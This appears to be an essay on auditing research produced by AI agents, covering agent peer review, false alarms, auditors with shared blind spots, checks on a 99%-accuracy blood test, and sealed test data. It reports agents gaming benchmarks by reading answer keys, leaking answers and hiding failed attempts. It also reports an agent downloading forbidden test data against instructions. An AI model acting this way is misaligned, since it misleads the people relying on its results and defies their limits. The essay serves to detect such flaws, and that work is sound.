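The preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 colleagues posted on 19 November 2026, reports the largest trial of agents checking each other. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked for twelve weeks and produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on language models. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each.

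The journal's referees, who read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The agent that edited the journal wrote that such referees cannot distinguish disclosed weaknesses from hidden ones.

When the referees were unavailable, the editor read the code of three submissions and, within 15 minutes, found a serious mismatch between the code and the claims in each. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After a warning from the editor, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

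Running code also helped to sort the referees' criticisms. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees' labels were therefore wrong for about half of the major criticisms and a fifth of the minor ones.

The agents were less reliable at interpreting results. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. In one study, agents presented thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

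Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. According to Maier, this finding comes from ratings by two language models that read only the text, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory. The ratings measure how rigorous a paper appears, so they can't replace checks of the code.

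### False alarms

An automated checker that flags most articles in a field does little to identify which ones have wrong conclusions, and it creates work for the people who have to examine its flags. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

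Some of the errors that AI flags are not errors. A widely shared post in 2026 announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026, *In defense of astrophysics*) asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of them. The first concerned a claim that galaxy simulations match observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and he found the AI's proposed correction barely readable. Durrett concludes that many of the supposed errors were mistakes by the AI. Torrey chose papers he knew, so his examples don't show what share of the 872 flags were mistaken.

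Auditors also differ greatly in how readily they flag work. When Sun and colleagues gave three models records of real programming sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions that needed a user's attention, but also 84% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, respectively. Both models were using the review tool, which usually reduced false alarms. A high detection rate is therefore meaningless unless researchers also report how often the auditor flags sound work.

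A flag is most useful when it comes with a test that could prove it wrong. If the flag is only a comment like "The proteins may have leaked", a human still has to do all the checking. A program that repeats the protein selection correctly shows whether the score changes.

### Auditors with the same blind spots

Adding auditors helps only if they make different mistakes. If two auditors each miss 20% of flaws independently, they would both miss the same flaw only 4% of the time. But if both run on the same model, there may be flaws that neither can detect. If the model never detects 15% of flaws and each auditor misses a random 6% of the rest, each still misses about 20%, but together they miss about 15%. Adding more copies would not reduce that below 15%.

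Maier mentions shared blind spots among the 936 agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models. Torres (2026, *No. 036*) summarises a similar experience from a protein design competition, where a separate reviewing agent helped but couldn't guarantee correct work because it shared the other agents' assumptions.

Using models from different companies should reduce the overlap, though they may have learned the same bad habits from published research. Access to evidence isn't enough either. When Sun and colleagues examined their monitors' failures, they found that in most cases the model had the relevant evidence in view and misjudged it. Label shuffles and negative controls help because their result doesn't depend on an auditor recognising the flaw, though somebody must still choose a suitable test.

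### 99% accuracy on 60 patients

Suppose a research agent reports that a blood test measuring 5,000 proteins is 99% accurate at distinguishing 30 patients with a cancer from 30 with a harmless condition.

Testing each of the 60 patients once can't produce 99% accuracy, because one error gives 98.3% and no errors give 100%. The agent may have averaged several rounds of cross-validation, such as 594 correct answers out of 600, or counted several samples per patient. It may also have reported a number from another experiment. A reader can immediately ask where the number came from, and can compare it with the label-noise ceiling if the cancer's misdiagnosis rate is known.

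The other checks take more time. The costs below are rough guesses for a study whose data and code are available.

| Check | Cost | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare diagnosis with plate, date and hospital | Minutes | All cancers on one plate: stop and measure the samples again | Diagnoses evenly spread: these differences can't explain 99% |
| Count distinct patients and search for similar samples | An hour | Repeats on both sides of the split: group them and rerun | Memorised patients are an unlikely explanation |
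| Read the code and logs | Hours | Test patients helped to choose proteins, or the agent hid failed attempts: the 99% is unusable | Errors may remain in steps outside the record |
| Remove the top proteins | Hours | One implausible protein carries the score: suspect an artefact | Many proteins contribute, through disease or handling |
| Repeat the selection inside each round | Hours | Score near 50%: no evidence of a working test | Score stays high: selection wasn't the cause |
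| Predict the plate among the harmless cases | Hours | The plate is easy to predict: retest within plates | No sign of an effect from the recorded plates |
| Shuffle labels and repeat everything | A day or more | Shuffled scores well above 50%: the analysis leaks | Only flaws linked to the real labels remain, or a real signal |
| Test the fixed model at another hospital | Months | Near 50%: the test doesn't work there | Near 99%: strong evidence, unless both hospitals share a flaw |

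The selection of proteins is worth checking early because it could produce the entire score. If the proteins were independent noise and the agent used all 60 patients to pick the best ten, the false accuracy would be about 92%, according to the formula for planted leakage. With the best 40, it would be 99%.

After the agent repeats the selection correctly, the new score may fall between chance and the original result. A classifier that guesses gets at least 38 of 60 patients right, or 63%, about once in 40 attempts, so a score of 60% would be little evidence of a signal. A score of 80% would be unlikely to come from guessing, but it could reflect either a useful but much weaker biomarker or another flaw, such as a batch effect.

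Passing a check makes a genuine result more likely only by ruling out other explanations. Suppose a reader initially gives a 50% chance to a selection leak, 25% to a batch effect, 10% to repeated patients and 15% to a real signal. If repeating the selection leaves the score at 99%, the leak is ruled out, and the chance of a real signal rises to 30% and that of a batch effect to 50%. A full shuffle of the labels wouldn't help distinguish these two, because both would pass it. Finding the diagnoses evenly spread over the plates would rule out a batch effect and raise the chance of a real signal to 60%.

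The shuffle can be expensive if the agent tried hundreds of analyses, because the agent has to repeat the whole search on each shuffled dataset. It's best to give the agent the shuffled data without saying that it's shuffled. If one search costs $50, 19 shuffles would cost $950 and could give a p-value of 0.05 at best, while 999 would cost about $50,000. An analyst who only wants to find a large leak can start with five or ten shuffles, since their scores should average about 50% if there is no leak.

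### Keeping the test data sealed

A cleaner approach is to keep the test data away from the agent from the start. Somebody else stores the labels, and the agent receives a score only after it submits one finished model. In their experiments, Luo and colleagues found that research systems that can see test scores tend to use them to choose what to report.

An agent may access held-out test data even when told not to. *DiscoveryAgent* describes agents predicting how mutations affect proteins, using a public benchmark. The team's own system downloaded the test data despite an instruction to avoid it. An audit agent identified the round when this happened, so the team returned to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the relevant websites and repeated the later rounds. They also excluded a competing system, Kosmos, because it had retrieved benchmark labels and scores from the internet.

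Sealing the test set prevents an agent from training on the test cases or choosing a model by its test score. It doesn't remove a batch effect, since a sealed third of the 60 samples would come from the same plates as the rest. It also stops working if the agent can submit repeatedly and see each score. And a sealed set of 20 patients would be too small to give a precise score.

### Checking ordinary scores too

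A reader who checked only near-perfect results would have missed several of the leaks in these audits. The leaked validation cases produced a score of 75%, and the agent that withdrew its own submission had reported 91.7%. In the protein benchmark, a median correlation of 0.551 ranked second among 113 methods, so a leak could lift a method to the top without making its score look unusually high.

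Checking every result in full would take too much work, but reviewers can run the quick checks on all of them and the laborious ones on a random sample. In the invented example of 1,000 studies from the section on ceilings, 933 scored 0.98 or less, and 240 of those were flawed. A random sample of 20 from the 933 would include at least one flawed study 99.7% of the time, and auditing it thoroughly would give a first estimate of how common flaws are among results that nobody had reason to doubt.
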